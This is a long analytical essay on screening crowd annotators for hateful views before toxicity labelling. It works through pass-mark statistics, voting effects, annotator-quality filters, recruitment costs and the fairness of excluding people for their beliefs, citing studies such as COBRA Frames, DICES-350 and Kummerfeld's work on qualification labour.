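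Compared with the four-of-five rule, the five-of-five rule excludes about 20 more people with hateful views and 88 more people without them. It is better only if admitting one person with hateful views is worse than wrongly excluding about four people without them. That may be true when one annotator decides each label, but it is less likely when ten people vote on every text.

The example also shows how demanding the third premise is. For most exclusions to be correct under the five-of-five rule, people without hateful views would have to answer each item as expected about 99.3% of the time, so a 98% success rate per item is too low.

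### More items and rarer views

Requesters can do better than either rule by using more items and still allowing one or two misses. The table uses the same 1,000 applicants and probabilities, and all the items are toxic.

| Pass mark | Excluded, of the 50 with hateful views | Excluded, of the other 950 | Correct exclusions | Hateful views among those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 34 | 91 | 27% | 1.9% |
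| 4 of 5 | 13 | 4 | 78% | 3.7% |
| 10 of 10 | 45 | 174 | 20% | 0.7% |
| 9 of 10 | 31 | 15 | 67% | 2.0% |
| 8 of 10 | 16 | 1 | 95% | 3.4% |
| 18 of 20 | 40 | 7 | 86% | 1.1% |

Requiring nine correct answers out of ten keeps out almost as many people with hateful views as requiring five out of five, but wrongly excludes 15 people instead of 91. That reduction is well worth five extra items. Adding items without allowing any mistakes wrongly excludes more people, because everyone has more chances to make one.

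Simulations in *Cheaper and Better* (2015) support using more control questions (questions with known answers). With 31 simulated annotators and 1,000 items with two possible answers, every method of selecting annotators did better with more control questions, because the requester's estimates of each annotator's reliability became less noisy.

Each control question takes effort away from the real task. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler studied this trade-off for numerical estimates, such as prices, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) gives their rule of thumb, which is to use as many control questions as the square root of the number of labels each annotator provides. An annotator who labels 100 comments would answer 10 control questions, and one who labels 400 would answer 20. This is only a rough guide, because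 Liu and colleagues used control questions to measure annotators' accuracy rather than to detect hostility.

If hateful views are rarer, a smaller share of exclusions are correct. When 10 of the 1,000 applicants hold such views instead of 50, only 7% of exclusions are correct under the five-of-five rule, and 41% under the four-of-five rule. A requester would then prefer the five-of-five rule only if they thought admitting one hostile annotator was worse than wrongly excluding about 22 acceptable ones.

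The example is just as sensitive to the quality of the items. If people without hateful views call each item toxic 95% of the time rather than 98%, the five-of-five rule excludes about 215 of them, and only 14% of exclusions are correct. A 95% rate may well be realistic for some items, given how many people gave unexpected ratings to extreme posts in the survey by Munzert and colleagues.

The 50 people with hateful views also may not answer candidly. If they guess what the requester wants and call each item toxic 95% of the time, the four-of-five rule excludes only about one of them. No pass mark can fix this, because a stricter one mostly excludes people who made honest mistakes.

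### When answers are not independent

The calculations assume that a person's mistakes are unrelated, but many have a common cause. Suppose that one in a hundred of the 950 people without hateful views reads the scale backwards and misses every item, and that the others make slightly fewer mistakes, so that average accuracy is still 98%. The four-of-five rule now wrongly excludes about 10 people instead of 4, because allowing one miss does not help people who have misunderstood the whole task. The share of exclusions that are correct drops from 78% to 56%.

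In the extreme case, 20% of the people with hateful views and 2% of everyone else miss every item, and the rest miss none. The averages are the same as before, but the check excludes 10 people with hateful views and 19 without them, whether it allows no misses or one. Using more items would not change this, since each person would still miss all of them or none.

A good set of items covers several groups, so an annotator who is hostile to only one of them may have only one item to get wrong. If that annotator always misses that item and answers the other four like anyone else, the five-of-five rule always excludes them, but the four-of-five rule does so only about 8% of the time. Allowing one miss when the items target different groups therefore makes the check nearly useless against this kind of annotator.

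One solution is to include two items for each of five groups and exclude applicants who miss both items for the same group. Anyone who always misses attacks on one group then fails, while only about 2 of the 950 people without hateful views fail by accident. But this rule excludes only about 9 of the 50 people with hateful views in the original example, whose misses are spread across all groups, so it would work best alongside an overall pass mark such as eight of ten.

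### Guessing and repeated answers

People who answer without reading are easier to catch, as long as the test also includes non-toxic items. A person who picks "toxic" or "not toxic" at random gets all five items right on a five-item test 1 time in 32. Allowing one miss raises the chance of passing to 6 in 32, or 19%, while requiring at least nine correct answers out of ten lowers it to about 1%. If the requester uses a four-point scale and also accepts "unsure" for toxic items, a random clicker has a 24% chance of passing five of them.

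An annotator who always answers "toxic" passes an all-toxic test at any pass mark, and may also pass an unbalanced test. With eight toxic items and two harmless ones, for example, they score 80%, which is above a 75% pass mark.

A pass mark based on kappa avoids this problem because an annotator who always gives the same answer scores zero. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* required a kappa of at least 0.65. In a balanced test with ten two-way items, one mistake gives a kappa of 0.8 and two give 0.6, so an annotator would need at least nine correct answers to pass.

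Harmless items, however, do little to identify people who are too lenient about toxicity. Suppose that five of the ten items are harmless and that everyone answers those correctly 98% of the time. A pass mark of nine out of ten then excludes 15 of the 50 people with hateful views and 15 of the other 950, compared with 31 and 15 when all ten items are toxic. A requester who wants to exclude both people with hateful views and people who always answer "toxic" should therefore add harmless items to the ten toxic ones, instead of replacing some of them, and score the two kinds separately.

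### Retries, explanations and review

Platforms differ in what happens to people who fail. On the data company Appen's platform, a job can begin with a quiz made up entirely of test questions. People who fail are not paid and can never work on that job, according to Appen's *Test Question Enabling and Quiz Mode*. Appen's *Guide To Test Question Settings Quality Control* says the requester sets a minimum accuracy that applies to both the quiz and the rest of the job. Another platform's help page, *How do I pass the qualification test?*, says applicants may get one or more retakes, but these are not guaranteed.

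A second attempt can make a strict pass mark much less harsh. Suppose that, in the worked example, everyone who fails the five-of-five rule gets one more try with five new items. Applicants are then excluded only if they fail twice, and the probability of that is 0.672² for people with hateful views and 0.096² for everyone else. The check excludes about 23 of the 50 people with hateful views and 9 of the 950 others, so 72% of exclusions are correct and 2.8% of those admitted hold hateful views. This is a reasonable compromise between the five-of-five and four-of-five rules.

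The new items matter because a retake with the same five would mainly test memory. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* points out that annotators can recognise and flag test questions that come from a small pool.

Explaining mistakes to applicants is kinder and usually good practice. Appen's *Test Question Best Practices* recommends a clear written reason for every expected answer, because test questions train people as well as test them. A requester looking for people who can apply a definition wants applicants who learn from their mistakes.

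If the check is meant to detect hostility, explanations given before a second attempt can make it ineffective. Suppose that, after reading them, people with hateful views give the expected answers as often as everyone else. The check then excludes only about 3 of the 50 applicants with hateful views and 9 of the 950 others. Of those admitted, 4.7% hold hateful views, barely less than the 5% among applicants. Requesters can reduce this problem by explaining the scale and the definition to everyone before the first attempt, using examples that don't appear in the check. This should prevent many misunderstandings without telling applicants which of their answers were wrong.

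The requester can also have someone review the failures. Annotators for *Eye of Judgement* (2025), an evaluation of Russian-language models, had to score at least 0.7 on an exam that measured how well their answers matched reference answers. Where an answer differed, a supervisor read the annotator's comments to judge how serious the difference was. When an annotator missed an attention check, Dorner and colleagues reviewed the person's work by hand and discarded it only if they found no evidence that the person had understood the task.

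An entry check could work the same way if it asked applicants to explain each answer in a sentence. Writing that a tweet is "just true" reveals much more than ticking "not toxic", and a person who misread the scale will usually make that obvious. A bigot can still claim to have clicked the wrong button. The review time depends on the pass mark. At five minutes per person, reviewing the 125 people who fail the five-of-five rule would take more than ten hours, but reviewing the 17 who fail the four-of-five rule would take less than an hour and a half.

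Reviewers should check the test questions as well as the annotators. *SemStyle* (2018), a project on image captions with a 70% pass mark, used test questions that its researchers considered clear, but they revised or removed the ones that annotators consistently got wrong. Appen automatically pauses a job when too many annotators miss and contest its test questions. It also advises requesters to rewrite unclear instructions, even when the expected answers are correct.

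In the worked example, about 29 of the 1,000 applicants would miss each item, including 19 without hateful views. If 100 miss one item, the requester should suspect the item before suspecting the applicants.

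## What exclusion does to the labels and the annotator pool

A check that removes most of the applicants with hateful views improves the labels only if those applicants would have changed them. That depends on how many annotators read each text, how the requester combines their answers and how evenly the annotators share the work. Exclusion also shrinks the pool, so recruitment takes longer and the pool may lack people whose judgement the requester needs.

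Nobody seems to have measured how excluding annotators with a check made of plainly toxic examples affects the labels or the annotator pool. The arithmetic of voting gives a rough idea of the benefit, and research on other ways of removing annotators gives some idea of the harm.

### Voting on a subtle post

Take a post that attacks a group in a roundabout way, so that ordinary annotators call it toxic only 60% of the time. Assume that "toxic" is the right label and that annotators with hateful views never choose it. If they make up a share h of the pool, the chance that a randomly chosen annotator says "toxic" is

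p = 0.6 × (1 − h)

and the chance that at least two out of three do so is

3p² − 2p³

With no hostile annotators in the pool, a majority of three says "toxic" 64.8% of the time. If 5% of the pool is hostile, that falls to 60.4%. A check that cut the hostile share to 1.9%, as the five-of-five rule did in the example with 1,000 applicants, would raise the rate of "toxic" majorities to 63.2%.

The check therefore recovers 2.8 of the 4.4 points lost on subtle attacks against groups that these annotators despise. If a dataset of 100,000 posts contained 5,000 such attacks, the check would correct about 140 labels. A classifier has to learn to recognise subtle attacks from these posts, so they may matter more than their share of the dataset, but the gain is still small.

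Excluding hostile annotators has a small effect on the labels because they rarely decide the majority vote. If 5% of annotators are hostile, about 86% of randomly drawn trios contain none of them. Another 13.5% contain one, and a toxic post then gets the right label only if both of the others call it toxic, which happens 36% of the time. Fewer than 1% of trios contain two or more, enough to decide the label by themselves.

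It would be natural to expect extra votes to dilute their influence further. For blatant posts this is true. If ordinary annotators call a post toxic 98% of the time, a 5% share of hostile annotators lowers the chance of a toxic label from 98% to 93.1% with one annotator, from 99.9% to 98.6% with three, and hardly at all with nine. For the subtle post, more votes make the difference larger:

| Share of labels from hostile annotators | One annotator says "toxic" | Majority of three | Majority of nine |
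|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 64.8% | 73.3% |
| 1.9% | 58.9% | 63.2% | 70.9% |
| 5% | 57.0% | 60.4% | 66.8% |
| 20% | 48.0% | 47.0% | 45.1% |

A majority vote amplifies the leading answer's margin. When nearly everyone agrees, a few dissenters don't change the result, but when the vote is close, a slightly smaller margin produces noticeably fewer correct labels. With nine votes per text, a requester therefore needs to worry about hostile annotators on arguable insults but not on crude ones.

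### When a few people do most of the work

The last row of the table could describe a pool in which only 5% of annotators have hateful views, if they did 20% of the labelling. The subtle post would then usually get the wrong label. The result depends on these annotators' share of the labels, which can be very different from their share of the pool when people can do as much work as they like.

Some projects are designed to limit any one annotator's influence. Kennedy and colleagues gave each annotator only 26 comments, so one hostile person could affect about 0.05% of the corpus. They also arranged for four annotators to read each comment.

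The Gab Hate Corpus, which contains 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, is at the other extreme. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) reports that it had 18 annotators and about three labels per post. The annotators labelled an average of 4,807 posts each, about 17% of the corpus, with a standard deviation of 3,185. An annotator one standard deviation above the average would have labelled 29%. If such a person never called subtle attacks toxic, the chance of a correct majority on the subtle attacks they labelled would drop from 64.8% to 36%. There is no reason to think any of the 18 did this, but a project of this kind has little protection if someone does.

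In a pool of thousands, the share of hostile annotators will be close to their share of the applicants. In a team of 18, it depends more on chance. If 5% of the people the team could recruit have hateful views, there is a 60% chance that at least one gets in. Cutting the share to 1.9% reduces that chance to about 29%. The check's average effect on the labels is no larger than in a big pool, but it also makes a really bad outcome less likely, which may matter more for a single project.

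Exclusion can concentrate the work among fewer people. If only a third of applicants pass and the requester does not recruit replacements, each remaining annotator has to label three times as many texts. A hostile annotator who passes the screening can then corrupt three times as many labels.

### When the requester keeps every label

Some researchers no longer reduce each text's labels to a single answer. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reviews research on tasks such as hate speech and toxicity and concludes that majority labels can bias the results, so including each annotator's perspective is crucial.

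Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues point out that people from a community under discussion may understand a text better than anyone else, but they are scarce on general crowdsourcing platforms and will usually be outvoted. They add that majority labels can be inconsistent, since two posts containing the same offensive phrase may get opposite labels because different people happened to read them.

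Their alternative is a classifier built on a shared language model, with a separate output that learns to predict each annotator's answers. Across seven yes-or-no tasks, this method matched or outperformed training on majority labels.

In a dataset like this, other annotators can't outvote a hostile one, so the hostile annotator's labels stay in the data. In the Gab corpus, those labels would train one of the 18 outputs. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues take a majority vote of the outputs to produce a final answer, so the hostile annotator's output could still be outvoted at that stage. They also use disagreement among the outputs to identify when the classifier is uncertain and a person should decide. An output that always labeled attacks on one group as acceptable would add to that disagreement, which might simply send more of those posts to a human moderator.

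If the dataset is supposed to record what people think, the case for exclusion is much weaker. In the example, 57% of the pool would call the post toxic, and removing the hostile annotators would wrongly raise that figure to 60%. A requester who wants to train a moderation tool can reasonably prefer the 60% figure, but should then describe the labels as the opinions of a selected group.

### Three ways to score annotators by their labels

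Fleisig and colleagues provide the best evidence on what happens when requesters remove too many annotators. They tested three filters that score annotators by how they labelled the real texts. None of the filters compares answers with known correct answers, so the results do not apply directly to an entry check, but they show what can go wrong when a requester treats disagreement as bad work.

The first filter is MACE, short for Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, assume that for each text an annotator either gives the correct label or "spams", meaning that they choose without regard to the text. The chance that an annotator gives label a is then

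P(a) = θ × C(a) + (1 − θ) × ξ(a)

where:

- θ (theta) is the annotator's competence, the chance that they are not spamming.
- C(a) is 1 if a is the correct label and 0 otherwise.
- ξ(a) (xi) is how often the annotator picks a when spamming, which is the same for every text.

The program starts from random values, without being given the correct labels. It estimates which labels are probably correct, uses them to re-estimate each annotator's θ, and repeats. On three language tasks that had right answers, the better version's estimates of θ correlated at 0.90 or 0.91 with annotators' real accuracy.

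Hovy and colleagues assume that annotators who try always get the label right. They admit this is not always true, but assume it to keep the model simple. The assumption fits toxicity poorly because the model can only represent an annotator who sincerely disagrees with the others as someone who spams part of the time.

The second filter is CrowdTruth, which Balayn and Bozzon also used. *CrowdTruth 2.0* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018) defines an annotator's quality as their average agreement with each of the other annotators, multiplied by their agreement with everyone else's combined answers. Texts on which people agree count for more, as do the answers of annotators who score well. Because these scores depend on one another, the program sets them all to 1 and recalculates until they settle.

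The method allows for ambiguity. Suppose ten other annotators split nine to one on a text. Ignoring the weights, siding with the nine earns a similarity of 0.99 with the ten's combined answer, and siding with the lone dissenter earns 0.11. If the ten split evenly, either answer earns 0.71. The penalty for disagreeing with the majority therefore shrinks to nothing as the split approaches even, but over many texts people with unusual opinions still score lower.

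The third filter scores each annotator by their average Cohen's kappa with all the others. Kappa compares how often two people agree (p_o) with how often they would agree by chance (p_e):

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

If two annotators each call 10% of texts toxic, they will agree on 82% by chance. Actual agreement of 91% then gives a kappa of 0.5.

These filters may easily miss an annotator who is hostile to one group. If attacks on that group make up 5% of the texts and the annotator mislabels only those, they are still right 95% of the time. An honest annotator who is a little stricter than most people could score worse.

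### What the filters removed

Fleisig and colleagues needed datasets that still contained the answers of known spammers. They considered 22 and could use only two, mostly because the researchers behind the others had never identified spammers or no longer had the spammers' answers.

For DICES-350, annotators in the United States judged whether the same 350 conversations with a chatbot were safe. The people talking to the chatbot had tried to provoke it into giving bad answers. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (*DICES Dataset*, 2023) removed 19 annotators for low-quality work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

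The other was a survey of Mechanical Turk annotators about pay, privacy and working conditions, from *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (Huang, Fleisig and Klein, 2023). Fleisig and colleagues used 16 of its questions, with seven-point scales. Respondents gave their opinions and did not judge any toxic texts.

For each filter, Fleisig and colleagues ranked the annotators, removed the lowest scorers, and counted how many people they had classified correctly as spammers or genuine annotators. Then they removed a few more and counted again.

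| | DICES-350 | Mechanical Turk survey |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 123 | 207 |
| Marked as spammers | 19 (15%) | 40 (19%) |
| Correct if the filter removes nobody | 85% | 81% |
| MACE and Cohen's kappa | Better than removing nobody while they removed under 10% | Never better than removing nobody |
| CrowdTruth | Soon worse than removing nobody | Never better than removing nobody |

Accuracy was highest when the filters removed only the lowest-scoring 2–4% of annotators. In DICES-350, that would be at most five people, so at least 14 of the 19 spammers would have stayed.

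A filter classifies annotators more accurately than removing nobody only if more than half of the people it removes are spammers, because each spammer removed adds one correct classification and each genuine annotator removed takes one away. In the Mechanical Turk survey, no filter met this condition at any cut-off.

Fleisig and colleagues also compared the average answer to each question after filtering with the average among people not marked as spammers. In the survey, the two averages stayed close until a filter had removed about 5% of people, and then diverged. In DICES-350, CrowdTruth made the averages worse much sooner than the other filters did. It also reduced the variety of answers fastest in both datasets, by removing people with less common opinions.

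The filters did badly mainly because real spammers were less random than the filters' designers had imagined. When Fleisig and colleagues added simulated spammers who clicked at random, all three filters detected them well. When the simulated spammers always gave the most common answer, CrowdTruth and kappa failed to detect them in either dataset. MACE detected every one in DICES-350 but failed in the survey, because most survey questions had the same most common answer and a person who always chose it looked highly competent.

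This result is tentative because it rests on only two datasets, and some of the people marked as spammers may have been genuine. Aroyo and colleagues removed people from DICES-350 partly for giving the same label throughout, so we would expect some of its spammers to be unusually repetitive. The survey avoids that problem because Huang and colleagues looked for spam in written answers, but its spammers were also harder to tell apart from everyone else.

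The 5% figure applies to filters that judge people by their answers to disputed questions, where honest disagreement and carelessness look alike. It does not limit how many applicants an entry check may turn away, because a check with carefully piloted items uses texts on which honest disagreement is rare. Fleisig and colleagues recommend such test items for detecting spammers, along with checks on the time people spend and their previous approval rates. They did not test whether the items would improve the labels or detect hateful views.

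#### Why higher agreement proves little

Higher agreement among annotators after the check does not show that the check worked. Hovy and colleagues explain that removing the people who agree least with the others always raises agreement, whatever the quality of their labels. There is also no natural point at which to stop, so a requester could continue until only one annotator remained.

An entry check selects people using different texts from those in the paid task, so agreement in the paid task will not automatically rise. But if the check favours people who think like the research team, agreement will probably rise even if the labels get no better.

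A small experiment would be more convincing. The requester could admit a random sample of the applicants who fail, keep their labels separate, and ask experts and members of the targeted groups to judge the disputed texts without knowing who labelled them. If the failed applicants' labels were no worse, the fourth premise would be false for that project.

### Who is left after a difficult test

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *COBRA Frames*, excluded far more candidates than the 2–4% that worked best for the filters. Of 300 candidates on Mechanical Turk, 109 (36%) passed the qualification test. They needed annotators to judge explanations of why a statement is offensive in a particular situation. For example, "I'm impressed that your English is so good" may be a compliment from a teacher to a student and an insult from a white person to a colleague who isn't white.

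The test checked whether candidates understood the parts of an explanation, such as the speaker's intent, the group targeted and the likely effect on that group. The researchers scored the answers and read the candidates' suggested explanations. Of those who passed, 64 described themselves as liberal, 21 as conservative and 24 as neutral.

Zhou and colleagues give no political breakdown of the 191 people who failed the test, so it may or may not have removed conservatives disproportionately. If the 300 candidates were evenly divided among liberals, conservatives and neutrals, 64% of the liberals passed and only 21% of the conservatives. But if the candidates included about 176 liberals, 58 conservatives and 66 neutrals, all three groups passed at the same rate and the test did not change the mix. The candidates could have leaned liberal because more liberals used the platform or chose to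 apply.

People might have failed the qualification test because they misunderstood the task, or because they understood it but rejected the idea that a compliment can be insulting, so even different pass rates would not show that the test was biased. Only the second reason has much to do with politics. Zhou and colleagues wanted a varied group of annotators, but they acknowledge that the test probably made the labels prescriptive, because it favoured one of several interpretations of offensiveness.

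To find out how a check changes the pool, a requester has to ask every applicant about their background before the check and compare those who pass with those who fail. The answers may be unreliable. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 52% of respondents said they answered questions about age untruthfully, 41.5% about gender and 32.2% about education. Applicants who suspect that they could be rejected for their politics have even more reason to lie.

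For DICES-350, Aroyo and colleagues planned for about 40 people in each of three age groups, but ended up with 49 in the youngest, 28 in the middle and 27 in the oldest. Removing people cannot have raised the youngest group above 40, so recruitment had already missed its target. We can't tell how much the removals added to the imbalance without counts from before and after them.

### Recruitment, delay and small groups

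The direct cost of a short check is low. A five-minute check paid at $15 an hour costs $1.25 per applicant. At the pass rate in *COBRA Frames*, hiring 100 annotators would mean testing about 275 people, for $344. If only 100 people apply, about 36 will pass, and they will take almost three times as long to finish the job as 100 annotators working at the same pace.

Removing annotators after they have done the work costs more. The quality filters that Sachdeva and colleagues describe discarded the work of 2,671 annotators in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. At $7 per annotator, that work had cost about $18,700. The number of comments also fell from 50,070 to 39,565. Removing a quarter of annotators at random would seldom remove all four who read the same comment, so the loss of comments probably had another cause as well. Hugging Face's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech* lists the same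 39,565 comments for the public release, but 7,912 annotators rather than the paper's 8,472.

An entry check avoids much of this waste if it can identify the same people in advance. It would not have caught everyone here, because some filters depended on how people behaved during the work.

Exclusions can also make it harder to recruit annotators later. The annotators whom Huang and colleagues surveyed were frustrated when requesters rejected their work automatically or without giving a reason. They avoid requesters who reject a lot of work or communicate badly. A platform may not record a failed entry check as rejected work, but an applicant who hears nothing more may be similarly frustrated.

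Losing annotators matters most in small groups. Suppose a requester recruits ten speakers of a dialect, none of whom has hateful views, and gives them a check that each has a 9.6% chance of failing by mistake, as under the five-of-five rule. The requester has a 64% chance of losing at least one of them and a 25% chance of losing two or more. If the items are harder for these speakers than for the people in the pilot, these chances will be higher. Losing two of the ten makes an estimate of the group's average opinion about 12% less precise.

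Excluding these annotators can also affect the labels. Suppose 5% of the pool belong to the group that the subtle post attacks and call it toxic 95% of the time, while everyone else does so 60% of the time. A majority of three then calls the post toxic 67.3% of the time. If the check excluded everyone in the targeted group, that figure would fall to 64.8%. This 2.5-point loss is nearly as large as the gain from removing hostile annotators. Excluding half of the group would lower the figure by 1.2 points. No reasonable check would exclude so many, but a requester who counts only the hostile people removed will overestimate the benefit.

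### The work needed to qualify

Many requesters screen people by their record on the platform, either instead of a check or in addition to one. On Mechanical Turk, for example, they can admit only people with a minimum number of approved tasks. Kummerfeld (2021), in *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing*, found that 5,000 was a common minimum and estimated how much work it takes to reach it.

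Annotators on Reddit reported that it took them between a month and a year, with a median of 2.25 months. The abstract describes this as full-time effort, but the calculation assumes 20 hours a week, or almost 200 hours in total. A handful of posts by people who succeeded is weak evidence, and the real average could be quite different.

The work is also badly paid, because many of the better-paying tasks are closed to newcomers. Kummerfeld cites a median wage of $2.54 an hour on the platform, compared with the US federal minimum of $7.25. Someone who worked 194 hours at the median wage would earn about $900 less than at the minimum. The tasks open to newcomers may also be unpleasant tasks that experienced annotators refuse, so people could read a lot of disturbing material to qualify for better work.

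A short check requires much less of applicants than this. Kummerfeld considers screening questions as an alternative, but objects that the people who fail them work for nothing. Paying everyone who takes the check would solve this, at $1.25 per applicant in the example above. Kummerfeld prefers a similar solution, in which a short paid task is open to nearly everyone and those who do well get a longer one. This approach could still produce a biased sample, which would be especially a problem for subjective tasks. A requester with enough annotators could give more weight to the underrepresented ones.

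Kummerfeld also tested whether annotators need long work records, using a sentiment task with 224 people and a task on identifying whom a text refers to with 216. Requiring 2,500 approved tasks gave about the same quality as requiring more. The percentage of past work that requesters had approved was more informative, and people below 99% did consistently poorly. But that percentage also depends on whether earlier requesters were fair. Neither task involved toxicity.

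Requiring both a long record and a pass on a strict check shrinks the annotator pool more than either requirement alone. If 40% of interested people have the record and 36% of those pass the check, only about one in seven qualifies.

### When a smaller pool is worth it

If applicants are plentiful, a check that works as well as the example assumes is good value. To get a similar improvement on the subtle post by adding votes, the requester would need five annotators per text instead of three, which gives a correct majority 63.0% of the time, and would pay for two-thirds more labels. Testing each applicant for a few minutes costs far less, and the requester can replace the people the check wrongly rejects.

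The case for screening is even stronger when each member of a small team will label thousands of texts, or when each text gets only one label. One hostile annotator can then do a lot of harm that nobody else's vote will correct. A requester in this position can justify losing some good applicants, provided a pilot has shown that the screening items are clear to the groups the requester most needs.

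Screening is harder to justify when the pool is large, each person labels a few texts, nine or ten people read each text, and most of the toxic texts are crude. In that case, voting already corrects nearly all the errors that screening would prevent. Screening also makes little sense for a study of how opinions vary, because it excludes people whose opinions the study is trying to measure. If applicants can guess the expected answers, screening shrinks the pool with almost no benefit.

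Annotators who speak a rare language or dialect may be impossible to replace. If a platform has only thirty suitable speakers, the five-of-five rule would wrongly turn away about three of them. Asking those three to explain their answers would take a few minutes, so there is no good reason to exclude them automatically.

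## Whether an annotator's views are a fair ground for exclusion

A check can improve the labels and still be unfair to the people it excludes. The fifth premise is that the exclusions are fair, both to applicants with hateful views and to those who fail for other reasons. In the example with 1,000 applicants, nearly three-quarters of the people excluded by the five-of-five rule were in the second group.

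### The people the labels are for

Requesters usually collect toxicity labels to help find and deal with abuse, and an annotator who thinks the abuse is deserved is badly suited to that job. Díaz and colleagues hold that requesters should choose which perspectives to include based on the dataset's purpose rather than convenience.

The harm from a wrong label also falls on someone other than the annotator. If an annotator calls an insult harmless and a classifier learns to let it through, the person it targets has to read it. In *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift*, Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues (2024) criticise majority voting partly because it gives everyone an equal vote, although some people are better informed than others and some have far more to lose from a model's decisions.

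Nobody has a right to a say in someone else's dataset. A requester is hiring people to do a job, and those it turns away can still hold and express their views. Fleisig and colleagues point out that it would be unreasonable to have people with no medical training label data that requires medical knowledge. It may be just as unreasonable to have people who despise a group judge insults against it.

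But the medical comparison is weaker than it looks. A requester can verify a medical degree without having an opinion about any particular X-ray. There is no comparable credential for judging toxicity, so the requester has to rely on its own opinion of what is toxic, which is what annotators are supposed to judge.

The nearest equivalent to a qualification is personal experience of abuse, which both papers treat as expertise. If people who have been targets know more about abuse, the requester can recruit more of them or give their labels more weight, without judging anyone else's beliefs. This is slower than a five-minute check, and the law may restrict hiring by demographic group, as OpenAI found. It also leaves hostile annotators in the pool, which matters when each person labels thousands of texts. Still, a requester should consider it before excluding people for their views.

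### Grading applicants by the team's opinions

The people who choose the check items also decide the right answers, so applicants fail by disagreeing with them. Fleisig and colleagues warn against confusing two meanings of "bias". If a requester treats the average label as the truth, an annotator whose labels are far from the average is statistically biased, but not necessarily prejudiced. The average may be the prejudiced answer when the text concerns a group the annotator belongs to. They cite research in which machine learning practitioners could not tell minority opinions from noise.

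A requester can reply that there is no neutral alternative. The requester has already chosen the definition of toxicity, the scale and the texts. If every annotator on a platform is admitted, whose opinions count depends on who works there, and Mechanical Turk's annotators in the United States are disproportionately white and young.

Even researchers who value disagreement between annotators set limits to it. *Whose Values?* (2025) describes perspectivism as the view that differences between annotators' labels are meaningful in themselves and not merely errors to remove. Although this view seems to count against the check, Fleisig and colleagues, who are sympathetic to it, consider clear-cut control samples a promising way to maintain quality. These are examples on which researchers are willing to assume that nobody could reasonably disagree.

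The word "reasonably" matters a lot here because calling someone's answer about whether a tweet is toxic unreasonable is partly a moral judgement. The team should be ready to defend that judgement.

Fleisig and colleagues observe that requesters seldom state the limits of acceptable disagreement. For example, an annotator might label a painting of a bird "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". Such limits are much harder to set for hate speech, and unwritten limits are hard to contest. The check is better in this respect than quietly outvoting annotators, because anyone who sees the items and their expected answers can dispute them. A requester who keeps the items permanently secret loses that advantage.

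Five tweets are also little evidence for such a conclusion about a person. The usual reply is that employers often reject people on thin evidence and that the applicant loses only one job. That is fair if the requester simply declines to hire, but it doesn't justify recording that the applicant holds hateful views or passing that on to the platform or other requesters, since most such records would be wrong in the example.

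### Beliefs, answers and rules

A requester could reject the earlier applicant, who marked the tweet calling an ethnic group vermin as "not toxic", on different grounds. Rejecting them for their posts on a racist forum excludes them for a belief, however well they might have labelled. If the requester rejects them only for their label on the tweet, they are excluded for an answer. And if the instructions stated that comparing an ethnic group to animals counts as toxic, the applicant has failed to follow a rule.

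Failure to follow a rule is the easiest of these grounds to defend. The applicant knew the standard and could have met it without changing their mind about anything, and the requester can point to the instruction the applicant ignored. Excluding someone for a belief is harder to defend, because it punishes people who hold it but would have labelled correctly. Excluding someone for a wrong answer falls between the two, because its fairness depends on whether the applicant could have known the answer was wrong.

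The imaginary team in *CrowdWorkSheets* excludes annotators for their answers to a check, in the hope of keeping out people with "harmful worldviews", but the check includes no questions about worldviews. Because the task is descriptive, a sincere answer breaks no rule, even if it appals the team.

The team could still try to defend the check as a test of whether applicants can apply a rule. The team gives annotators the usual definition of toxicity and deliberately leaves it open to interpretation, but even an open definition has clear cases. Calling people vermin is disrespectful on any ordinary reading, so an applicant who has seen the definition and denies this has misapplied it.

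This is probably the fairest basis for the check, but the team would have to accept every bigot who applies the definition correctly, and it could no longer claim to have screened out hateful views.

### Whose judgement the labels record

Fleisig and colleagues describe a spectrum of labelling tasks from "democratic", where everyone's view counts equally, to "expert-driven", where the requester seeks only some people's views. They want requesters to choose a point on the spectrum openly instead of defaulting to a majority vote.

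A study of what a population thinks is meant to count everyone's views. If researchers drop people with hateful views before collecting answers, the results will overstate how tolerant the public is.

A task that applies a platform's policy is different, because the platform has already decided what is allowed. Díaz and colleagues suggest that the instructions for such a task may need to tell annotators not to rely on their own experience. An applicant's beliefs then matter only if they keep the applicant from applying the policy, so the requester can fairly require a high score on a test of the policy and has little reason to ask about anything else.

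It is harder to say who should take part when a community is choosing its own rules. Fleisig and colleagues think all members' views are important in that case. Taken literally, this includes members who would like to drive other members out. The community can protect the others without taking away anyone's vote if it first adopts a written rule against slurs and threats that no vote can change, and then lets everyone, bigots included, have a say on the rest. Fleisig and colleagues cite Edenberg and Wood, who argue that free societies can find fair terms of cooperation without everyone agreeing.

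The imaginary project in *CrowdWorkSheets* is closer to the expert end, since it seeks out people with experience of online harassment. Excluding some applicants fits that aim. The labels would mislead if a later user cited them as evidence of what people in general find toxic, which is an easy mistake with a public benchmark.

### When the requester's values point the other way

The check may seem obviously fair to people who share the team's values, so a useful test is to imagine a team with different values using it.

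xAI, the company behind Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, is a real example of such a team. Snoswell, in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?*, relates that, according to a press investigation, xAI instructed its annotators, whom it calls "AI tutors", to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". The company's onboarding documents also reportedly said that Grok should not impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias, and should not claim that both sides of a debate have merit when they do not. xAI's outlook is no secret. In March 2026, Musk and others were promoting a new version of Grok for its "non woke" answers, as Miller (2026), in *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*, reported.

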